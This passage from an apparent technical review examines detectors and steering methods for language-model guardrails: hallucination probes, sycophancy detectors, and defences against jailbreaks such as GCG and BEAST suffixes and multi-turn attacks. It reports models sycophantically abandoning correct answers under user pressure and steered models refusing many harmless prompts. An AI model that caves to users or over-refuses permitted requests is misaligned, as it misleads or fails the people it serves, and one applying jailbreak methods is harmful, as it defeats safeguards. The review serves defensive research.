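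|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence beat the probe on all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe had the advantage of being scored at the best of five token positions. The size of the gap is less certain, because the paper's abstract gives 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B but the AUROCs in its table differ by 0.101.

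These results seem to conflict with those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes easily beat confidence measures on long answers. Answer length probably explains some of the difference. In a one-word answer, a low probability usually means doubt about the fact, while in a long text it may only mean that the sentence could have continued in many ways. On short trivia answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a confidence measure also slightly beat Obeso and colleagues' linear probe (AUROC 0.938 against 0.918). Obeso and colleagues also had about 25,000 training examples, while Roy and colleagues had 500 questions per model.

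Roy and colleagues also tested whether they could correct errors by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations just before the answer. They tried six strengths, some positive and some negative, and none corrected a single wrong answer in any of the seven models.

It is suspicious that steering corrected none of the wrong answers. The models got about 2,400 questions wrong between them, so steering all of these at six strengths would produce more than 14,000 new answers. If the steering had much effect, a few of those should have been correct by luck. Roy and colleagues also report no corrections when the models chose words with some randomness, although resampling alone sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The steering may have barely changed the answers, or the experiment may contain an error.

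We should also expect few corrections because changing the model's activations can't supply the footballer's birth date if the model never stored it. Ferrando and colleagues' steering changed whether the model tried to answer, which doesn't require the missing fact.

Roy and colleagues see one remaining use for probes, which is to flag a question before the model writes anything, when a confidence score based on the answer's tokens isn't yet available. The system could then search for documents first or decline the question.

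The evidence for this use is weak. On the four models with more than a billion parameters, the probe's AUROC before the answer was only 0.60 to 0.66. Roy and colleagues found a significantly stronger signal before the answer than four tokens into it for two of the seven models, but neither result remains significant after correction for multiple tests, although they report that one does. Under the correction they name, the smallest of the seven p-values must be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, and theirs is 0.012. The entropy probes and the "unknown" feature described above are better evidence that early flags can work. Even so, flags this unreliable are better suited to triggering a minor step, such as a document search, than a refusal.

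### Benchmarks that inflate scores

Some of the highest scores for hallucination detectors come from flawed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In four of the benchmarks, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording between the two.

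A baseline that measured only text similarity scored 0.98 AUROC on HaluEval, one of these benchmarks. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, uses changes in activations between upper layers and scored 0.96. When they repeated the test with answers the model had generated itself, DRIFT scored 0.62.

The argument depends on the text baseline, but the published formula can't have produced the baseline's scores. The formula compares the correct answer with the hallucinated one, which gives a single number per pair and so can't rank one answer above the other. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence of the problem because it doesn't rely on the baseline.

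The next table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on three of the benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains popular misconceptions, HaluBench has questions from several fields, and RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents. SAPLMA is an older probe that uses a single layer.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
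| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Average token probability | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Activation variance | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Text similarity | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not reported |

The two supervised probes did best on HaluBench, each averaging about 0.88 across the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a real internal signal and write that text similarity is at chance on such data. But text similarity scores 0.77 in their own table, so wording probably explains part of the probes' success.

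The benchmark may also understate how well methods based on the model's own uncertainty work. Other models presumably wrote the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth, since both datasets are older than Llama 3.3 70B and came with labelled answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated by the model. If so, Llama was only reading the answers, and its activations might show little of the uncertainty another model had when it invented a fact. This could help explain why semantic entropy probes did worse here than in Kossen and colleagues' tests.

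TruthfulQA comes closest to testing false beliefs. Average token probability did no better than guessing, as one would expect if the model assigns a popular myth as much probability as the truth. Activation variance, which measures how much the activations differ across ten sampled answers, scored 0.27, so it usually ranked false answers as less suspicious than true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model repeats confidently. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the method's trained classifier should have learned that low variance meant a false answer on this benchmark.

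SAPLMA's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.634 on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.874 on Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models have probably learned that more of the benchmark's myths are false. A probe that detects such a myth relies on correct knowledge inside the model, so the result doesn't show that probes can find errors the model has learned as fact.

On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes one score of 0.39 and one of 0.78. The test set had about 100 answers, roughly 31 of them hallucinated, so guessing would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. Every method except activation variance, which scored 0.78, is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. If that result holds up, it would matter for any application that answers from documents. It should be repeated on a larger test set, particularly given the method's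 odd result on TruthfulQA.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) proposes another way to detect hallucinations when a model answers from a supplied document. It adds semantic entropy probes to an existing method for detecting when the model relies on stored knowledge rather than the document. Until such methods succeed on larger tests, a text classifier that compares the answer with the document is the safer choice for this kind of error.

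Builders should test a hallucination detector by having the monitored model answer questions, then labelling its answers. The questions should cover obscure subjects, popular myths and supplied documents, with separate results for each, because a good average could hide a complete failure on myths.

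## Detecting sycophancy

A tester can label an answer as a hallucination by comparing it with the facts or a document, but labeling it as sycophantic requires comparing it with the answer the model would have given if the user hadn't revealed what they wanted to hear. Most studies of sycophancy detectors only approximate that comparison, so their accuracy figures need careful reading.

### Asking the same question with and without the user's opinion

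Suppose a user writes, "I think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1905, is that right?", and three models all reply, "Yes, it opened in 1905." To find out which are sycophantic, a tester asks each model for the date, say, 20 times without an opinion and 20 times with the user's opinion.

| Model | Says 1905 when asked neutrally | Says 1905 after the user suggests it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Sycophancy |
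| B | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | False belief |
| C | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Some of each |

For model C, the user's opinion raised the rate of saying 1905 from 20% to 60%. If the opinion never stops the model from saying 1905 when it otherwise would have, a third of its agreements would have happened anyway. The tester can therefore measure how sycophantic the model is on this question, but can't be certain from the wording of any one reply whether the opinion caused it.

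Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, using six models and about 6,200 questions. Each question had a neutral version, a version in which the user says "I think the answer might be" followed by a suggestion, and a version that attributes the suggestion to an authority such as a Stanford professor. The suggestion always differed from the correct answer, if there was one, and from the model's answer to the neutral version, so the model could agree only by changing its answer.

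When Llama 3.1 8B answered directly, it adopted the user's suggestion on 51% of the factual questions it had originally got right and 73% of those it had got wrong. In 23 of 24 comparisons across the six models, giving in was more common when the model's neutral answer had been wrong. Giving in loses a correct answer only when the model was originally right. A model that is unsure may have good reason to defer, so the builder has to decide whether to count such cases as sycophancy.

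A model that changes its answer under pressure can also be correcting a mistake. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma 3 4B factual questions and then expressed polite doubt about each answer. The model went from right to wrong on 21% of questions and from wrong to right on 11%. If a detector flagged every such reversal, about a third of its flags would be for useful corrections.

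### Facts, opinions and flattery

Testing whether a model gives in on a fact, endorses an opinion or flatters someone requires a different comparison in each case. For a fact, the tester can check whether the model abandoned a correct answer. An opinion has no correct answer, so the tester can check only whether the model's stance moved towards the user's. For flattery, the tester can present the same essay or idea as the user's own and as a stranger's, then compare the praise. Syco-Bench, a set of sycophancy tests, includes such a comparison.

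In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether one probe can detect both of the first two forms. In their factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." In their opinion conversations, the assistant first takes a neutral position on the user's opinion. The researchers had GPT-5 label whether the assistant's next reply gave in, then trained linear probes on the activation at the end of that reply.

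| Model and test data | Probe trained on the same form (AUROC) | Probe trained on the other form (AUROC) | Word counts (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

A probe trained on one form worked fairly well on the other in Gemma but lost much of its accuracy in Llama. The difference-of-means directions for the two forms pointed almost the same way in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but were close to perpendicular in Llama (−0.11). Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two forms similarly and Llama represents them separately.

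Another possibility is that Gemma uses the same stock phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, while Llama doesn't. Training the word-count classifier on one form of sycophancy and testing it on the other would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Whichever is right, a builder can train probes on both forms without hurting performance, since the combined probes matched or beat the specialised ones on every test.

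The labels are also less reliable than they look. GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first reply, so a model that later abandoned the correction may never have treated it as true. A person who checked 100 labels agreed with 88 of them. One reply labeled as standing firm said only that the assistant understood the user's disagreement and that questioning beliefs is good, without giving in or defending the correction.

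No comparable transfer test covers flattery, but Baez and colleagues report that Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) steered sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently. A probe trained on agreement may therefore miss praise.

### Attention heads and SAE features

Genadi and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer updates), feed-forward blocks, and attention heads of two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained a linear probe at each location to tell replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it.

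In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on the feed-forward blocks reached up to 97.3%. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal, so the heads aren't needed for detection alone. They worked better than the other components when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy by steering along each probe's direction.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned |
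|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering the attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Steering the heads in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

A direction that detects a behaviour very well can therefore be nearly useless for changing it. Even for Llama's heads, a random direction produced about a third of the improvement, so the improvement is only partly due to the choice of direction.

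The wording of the replies probably explains part of the near-perfect accuracy. In Genadi and colleagues' example of a sycophantic reply, the model apologises and says the user is absolutely correct to question it, while the contrasting reply politely disagrees. The heads that were best for detection also attended strongly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. But a model can apologise without giving in. In one steered reply, the model briefly apologised and then gave the correct answer about dinosaurs.

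A general truth probe would be a poor substitute for a sycophancy probe. Steering Gemma along a previously published truthfulness direction made it more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in to users. In the attention heads, the truthfulness and sycophancy directions were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine similarity of −0.22.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, instead trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from several layers of Gemma 2, using each feature's maximum and mean over the text. The probe reached 93–100% accuracy on familiar data. A probe on raw activations reached 100%, which the researchers treat as the ceiling. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they report about 80% for the SAE probe and 60% for the raw one. They don't reconcile the two sets of figures, so the study doesn't show which input is better.

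To produce the probe's training data, Google's Gemini answered each question once in neutral form and once with a false belief inserted, such as a claim that an expert panel had already agreed on the answer. If the probe saw these prompts along with the replies, it could have learned to detect pressure in the prompt instead of sycophancy in the reply. And because Gemini wrote the replies, the activations show how Gemma processes another model's sycophancy, which may differ from what happens when Gemma itself is sycophantic.

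O'Brien and colleagues used the probe to choose about 3% of neurons for retraining. In the smaller Gemma, retraining cut the preference for sycophantic answers from 91% to 50% on questions about language technology and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but raised it from 50% to 80% on politics.

### A detector trained on graded rewrites

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that measures how sycophantic a reply is. They start with a reply that the model wrote when instructed to be neutral. The model then rewrites it three times, each time making the previous version more sycophantic. Three steps in the other direction produce replies that increasingly reject the user's view. This gives seven versions of each reply, from −3 (most rejecting) to +3 (most sycophantic).

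The researchers then pass each version through an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They keep a feature only if its average activation never falls from one step to the next, from 0 to +3 or from 0 to −3. For example, they would keep a feature with averages of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 but drop one with 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.2. They then train a simple classifier on the remaining features to sort replies into rejecting (−3), neutral (0) and sycophantic (+3).

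The classifier got 98.3% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to make the same judgement, got 60.0% right, or 63.9% with examples in its instructions. Much of that gap may come from the meaning of "neutral", which the classifier had learned from the researchers' examples, while Gemini had to infer it from its prompt. When a smaller Gemini model rated the replies from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy, those labelled neutral averaged 6.0, with a median of 8. A judge that identified every reply labelled −3 or +3 but called all the neutral ones sycophantic would score 67%.

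Filtering the features made no difference on the main test set, where a classifier on all the SAE features also reached 98.3%. Filtering did help on three new sets of scenarios, about culture, office life and policy outside the United States. On these, the best filtered classifier scored 98.3–100%, compared with 90.0–96.7% for the unfiltered one. All the classifiers' scores on these sets are multiples of one sixtieth, so each set probably contained only 60 replies. The largest gap, 10 points, would then be a difference of six replies.

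Bohacek and colleagues do not compare their detector with word counts or a probe on raw activations. They report that politeness, length and other measures of style changed only modestly between levels, but a classifier can combine many small differences to tell the levels apart. The labels also describe what the model was told to write, not whether the user's cue changed its judgment. The detector may therefore measure an ingratiating manner well but miss a brief, polite reply that abandons a correct answer.

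Feature labels may not help a reviewer much either. One of the features that tracked sycophancy was automatically labeled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities". The researchers had to generate new labels from their own data.

### Agreement that develops during reasoning

Reasoning models give a monitor more text to work with. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tried to find the sentence where such a model commits to the user's wrong answer. The test used school science questions that each model answered correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally. Before each question, the user shared a personal stake in the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. In one conversation, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about plate boundaries.

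For each sentence of the reasoning, the model finished the text 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The importance of the sentence is

share of correct answers from before it − share of correct answers from after it.

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 counts as a sycophantic anchor. This measure is closer to the definition of sycophancy than a judge's opinion of the wording, because it captures the sentence's effect on the answer.

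The reported counts are hard to reconcile with that definition. After an anchor, the share of correct answers must return to at least 50% before another can occur. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations with the Llama-based model, but the reported percentages imply that at most about 140 of those conversations contained strong anchors of either kind. Those 140 would have to average more than ten collapses and recoveries each. The labels may come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes.

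Linear probes achieved 74–85% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) in distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. To find out when the signal appears, Duszenko also trained probes at the end of the prompt and at the tokens leading up to the anchor.

| Model | Accuracy at the end of the prompt | Accuracy at the anchor |
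|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Falcon-H1R, 7 billion | 66.7% | 78.4% |

In three of the four models, more than half of the probe's advantage over the 50% expected from guessing was present before the reasoning began. In the Llama-based model, the prompt was nearly uninformative. Duszenko's conclusion that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt therefore fits the Llama-based model better than the other three.

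Feng and colleagues found a similar mixture in three other open models. They translated activations at each layer into scores for possible answers, then tracked the gap between the scores for the model's neutral answer and the user's suggestion. After a biased prompt, the final layer's scores already favoured the suggestion before the model wrote anything. This preference then grew, shrank or reversed as the reasoning continued. Some of that change results from the analysis itself, because the researchers grouped conversations by their final answers. The method also needs both candidate answers in advance, so it suits research better than live monitoring.

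Reasoning usually made the models less likely to give in, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to. When it reasoned first, it adopted the user's suggestion on 17% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 8% when it answered directly.

The length, grammar and sentiment of the reasoning barely changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, but the content did provide clues. On factual questions where the models gave in, the most common flaw was reasoning that supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly switched to the user's. A text classifier that checks whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning might catch many of these cases without access to activations.

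### Persona vectors and the effect of having a listener

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are difference-of-means directions for character traits, including sycophancy. They can serve as probes, and subtracting one during generation should weaken the trait.

Bohacek and colleagues used persona vectors for steering on 50 scenarios and measured the share of sycophantic traits that remained. The share was 0.43 with persona vectors and 0.33 with either their own features or a well-chosen instruction in the prompt. But the result for their own features was the best of ten versions of their method, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.48. With so few scenarios, picking the best version could explain much of the difference. The comparison also tested steering, so it doesn't show how well a persona vector detects sycophancy.

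In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) suspected that "addressivity", their term for the quality of being directed at someone, contributed to sycophancy. A base model, trained only to predict text, continues whatever it receives. Further training turns it into a chat model that addresses someone and tries to satisfy them.

Researchers found SAE features for sycophancy by comparing inputs with the same content but different cues, such as an opinion attributed to the user or to a friend. When they strengthened one such feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the share of correct answers the model abandoned when challenged rose from 75% to 85%. Across several benchmarks, steering changed sycophancy significantly in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for that model and 54 of 60 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the base versions, it did so in 0 of 32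 comparisons for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. Ten of the 60 comparisons for the Llama chat model are duplicates because two settings used the same feature, but the contrast with the base models remains large.

Sun and colleagues also trained models in which the other speaker was always called "John" instead of "user". The models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John. Having a listener seems to matter more than who the listener is. That makes addressivity a poor detector, since nearly every chat has a listener, but it could be a useful target for training.

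### What word counts leave for internal signals

In the study of facts and opinions, word counts alone scored 0.84–0.97 AUROC, and the probes beat them by 0.01 to 0.08. Duszenko made the same comparison on sentences from the reasoning, using a lower importance threshold of 0.2.

| Reasoning model | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion | 74.0% | 74.4% |
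| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R, 7 billion | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe was clearly better only on the Llama-based model. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, it also led on the two Qwen-based models, by 5.1 and 3.1 points. Several anchors often came from the same conversation, so if the training and test sets shared conversations, both methods could have scored higher by recognising the topic.

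On Falcon, word counts beat the probe by 8.7 points. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines two architectures, keeps the relevant information in a part that the probe didn't read. But the paper reports contradictory results for probes at layer 34, with 79.3% accuracy in one test and exactly 50% elsewhere. A fault in the experiment could therefore explain the probe's lower score.

These comparisons suggest a modest role for internal signals. When a model gives in openly, the text usually shows it, so a text classifier may be enough. Activations should help most when the reply is the same whether or not the model is giving in, as with the models that all answered "1905". A direct test would collect identical replies to questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally and to questions it doesn't. Word counts on the reply would do no better than guessing, so a detector that did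 better would have to be using the question or the model's internal state.

None of these studies ran that test, but Bajwa and Poesio came closer by including honest agreement with users who were right. Their best sycophancy probe scored 0.879.

A probe should also be compared with the simpler method of asking the question again without the user's opinion. This method applies the definition of sycophancy directly and works on closed models, but it requires a second answer and a reliable way to remove the opinion. A single repeat may also mislead if the model's answers vary, as model C's did.

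False alarms are less of a problem here than for rare attacks because sycophancy is common when users push back. In the test of Gemma 3 4B, 21% of challenges made the model abandon a correct answer. At that rate, if a detector had 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. That share would be lower in ordinary conversations, where users challenge the model less often.

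The detectors in these studies are research prototypes for open models with at most 12 billion parameters. The activation classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for live traffic target weapons and cyber misuse, and it is unclear whether any AI company also runs one for sycophancy.

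## Choosing what happens when a detector fires

The operator of a guardrail has to decide what happens when the detector fires. That decision largely determines how many false alarms are acceptable, because some actions are far worse for the user than others.

| Action | What happens | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system records the exchange and changes nothing | Some privacy, if staff later read the record |
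| Escalate | A stronger model or a person checks the exchange | A short delay for a model; a long one for a person, who also reads a private conversation |
| Block | A stock refusal replaces the reply | The answer |
| Regenerate | The model writes a new reply under extra instructions | A longer wait, and perhaps a worse answer |
| Look up a source | The system searches for documents and the model answers from them | A longer wait |
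| Warn | The reply appears with a note or a highlighted detail | Needless doubt about a correct answer |
| Steer | The system alters the model's activations as it writes | A worse answer, with no sign that anything changed |

### Matching the action to the target

For jailbreaks, escalating and then blocking makes the most sense. A warning would be useless, since the user wants the harmful answer. In a cascade like Anthropic's, most harmless users who set off the first detector notice a short delay at most. A false alarm at the last stage is worse, because someone like a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is dangerous gets a refusal and may need the answer quickly. Human review is too slow for live replies, so it suits accounts that set off repeated alarms.

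A suspected hallucination should usually trigger a search. If the search finds a relevant document, the model can answer from it. If not, the system can mark the doubtful detail. A false alarm then delays the user or makes them less confident in a correct answer. Blocking does more harm. When Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop answers, they could reduce hallucinations meaningfully only by losing about half of the correct answers. Warnings also have to be right fairly often, or users will learn to ignore them. If the answer contradicts a document the user supplied, the system can skip the search and regenerate the answer with the relevant passage in the prompt.

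For suspected sycophancy, the system can ask the model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the two answers. If they agree, it sends the original reply, and a false alarm only delays it. If they differ, it can send the neutral answer or show both. Telling the model to disagree is riskier, because a false alarm could then make it contradict a user who is right. Removing the opinion can also remove useful evidence, such as a measurement the user took. An operator who doesn't yet know how a sycophancy detector performs on its own traffic should probably start by logging alarms without acting on them. The operator can still use the log to check whether a new version of the model sets off more alarms than the old one.

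### How steering works

Steering adds a scaled direction to the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. The direction can be a difference of means or a probe's weights. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever v represents. The later layers then process h′ as if the model had computed it.

With a sparse autoencoder, the operator can instead "clamp" a feature, which means setting it to a fixed value c whatever its current value zᵢ. The system then decodes the edited features and adds back the reconstruction error. The decoder's output is a sum with one direction per feature, so only one term changes. If dᵢ is that feature's direction, the result is

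h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

For example, suppose h = (1.0, 0.2), the feature's value is 0.5, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). Clamping the feature to 2 adds (2 − 0.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), which gives h′ = (1.9, 1.4). Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

### Making Phi-3 Mini refuse more often

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. They asked the model to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, it refused, and they found 52 SAE features that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each feature in turn at an activation of 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them framed as role-play. Their main experiments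 used the feature that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts.

The table compares two clamp values with the unmodified model and with a prompt instruction to consider safety. In the multi-turn attacks, another language model writes the attacker's messages.

| Measure | No change | Instruction | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
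| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| XSTest's safe prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model harder to jailbreak, but clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The feature seems to have made the model more reluctant in general, much as lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more harmful and harmless prompts alike. The instruction stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than steering did, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it made the model refuse over half of XSTest's safe prompts.

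The loss of accuracy is harder to explain than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the knowledge and maths questions. The model got more of them wrong, and on multiple-choice questions it picked option C far too often. They also steered a feature for philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, and accuracy fell again. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from refusal in particular.

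Results from the main feature may overstate how much clamping harms the model's performance. Another feature, also clamped to 12, made the model refuse 79.1% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 19.5% of harmless ones, and maths accuracy fell only to 76.9%. At least on these measures, that is a better trade-off than the main feature gave at either setting, though knowledge accuracy still fell to 57.5%.

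Gentler steering was enough against gibberish suffixes found by an optimisation algorithm. Clamping both features to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 13.0%, while maths accuracy rose slightly to 84.5%. However, the researchers had optimised the suffixes against the unsteered model, and an attacker who optimised them against the steered model would probably succeed more often.

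All these experiments steered the model on every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most users unaffected. Steering with the feature clamped to 10 lowers maths accuracy by 12.5 points. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate switched steering on, average accuracy on harmless maths questions would fall by only about 0.13 points, but accuracy on the wrongly flagged questions would still fall by the full 12.5.

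### Context-Conditioned Delta Steering

A team mostly from Apple reports much better results from choosing features differently. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for what a jailbreak changes in the model's representation of a request. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, has four steps:

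1. Take a harmful request on its own, and the same request inside a jailbreak template.
2. Average each SAE feature over the tokens of the request, ignoring the template's own tokens, and subtract the average inside the jailbreak from the average outside it.
3. Repeat this for about 2,000 pairs and keep the features that shift consistently in one direction, according to a statistical test. Drop any feature that changes in more than 95% of pairs, since it probably reflects the style of the templates.
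4. Rank the remaining features by their typical shift relative to its spread, and steer the top n.

If Δᵢ is the average shift of feature i, steering adds αΔᵢ to each selected feature. This pushes the activation back towards the way the model represents the undisguised request, which its training taught it to refuse. The amounts are fixed, so the decoder always turns them into the same vector:

h′ = h + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …),

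where the sum covers the selected features. The operator can compute this vector once and then run the model without the SAE.

Assogba and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the features using five jailbreak templates and tested them on thirteen attacks, including six that rewrite the request entirely and one in which another model refines its prompt for up to twenty turns. The most similar method they compared was contrastive activation addition, which steers raw activations along a difference of means. At similar levels of safety, the SAE method preserved more usefulness on all four models. It did better in 11 of 12 comparisons of general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, and tied in the other. The gap widened on attacks that neither method had seen.

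As the steering got stronger, the models followed instructions less well, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. The usefulness score also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which were one of the largest drawbacks on Phi-3 Mini. On three of the four models, a method that fine-tunes the weights reached higher peak safety than any of the steering methods, although the operator can't adjust its strength afterwards.

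The SAE can help with steering even though raw probes usually beat SAE probes at detection. The vector that this method adds is itself a direction in the raw activations, and the SAE helps find it. A steering vector should also leave unrelated behaviour alone, whereas a probe can use any number that helps separate the classes. Limiting the vector to selected features may help it avoid unrelated effects. The researchers' tests fit this explanation. When they steered SAE features without matching tokens or filtering features statistically, the model became safe but nearly useless.

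They also found that effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of features. That may be one reason for the poor results on Phi-3 Mini, where the main experiments steered a single feature.

### Passing every activation through an SAE

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) uses a simpler defence, with no detector or steering direction. It replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The steering methods above add the reconstruction error back to protect the model's other abilities, but this defence discards the error, since doing so may remove some of what an attack relies on.

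The researchers tested the method mainly with GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's gradients to find gibberish suffixes that make the model comply. GCG optimised its suffixes directly against the model with the SAE in place, which is a much fairer test than reusing old suffixes. The median success rate across six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. With BEAST, an attack that searches for suffixes without gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. The paper's headline claim is up to a fivefold reduction, but the typical reduction is twofold to threefold.

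The results for each model show a problem with the GCG figures. The last column lists how often the model with the SAE answered the same harmful requests without a suffix.

| Model | Original, with suffix | With SAE, with suffix | With SAE, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 41.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
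| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

On the last three models, the optimised suffix worked no better than a plain request, so an attacker could leave it out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 18.8% to 26.1%. On that model, the SAE therefore at best lowers an attacker's success rate from 49.5% to 26.1%, not to 14.2%.

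The SAE had a weaker effect on ready-made jailbreak prompts. With it, their average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when scored by one automatic judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% when scored by another. A third scoring method, which checks for refusal phrases, showed no meaningful difference.

Saiyed and colleagues found that sparser SAEs protected Gemma 2 9B better. Suffixes optimised against the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features per token, compared with 21.2% with about 310. But an SAE with fewer active features usually reconstructs the activation less accurately, so the settings that protect best may also reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks the most. Saiyed and colleagues don't report that accuracy, which is a serious omission because their method discards information from every prompt.

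### Preference training, steering and blocking compared

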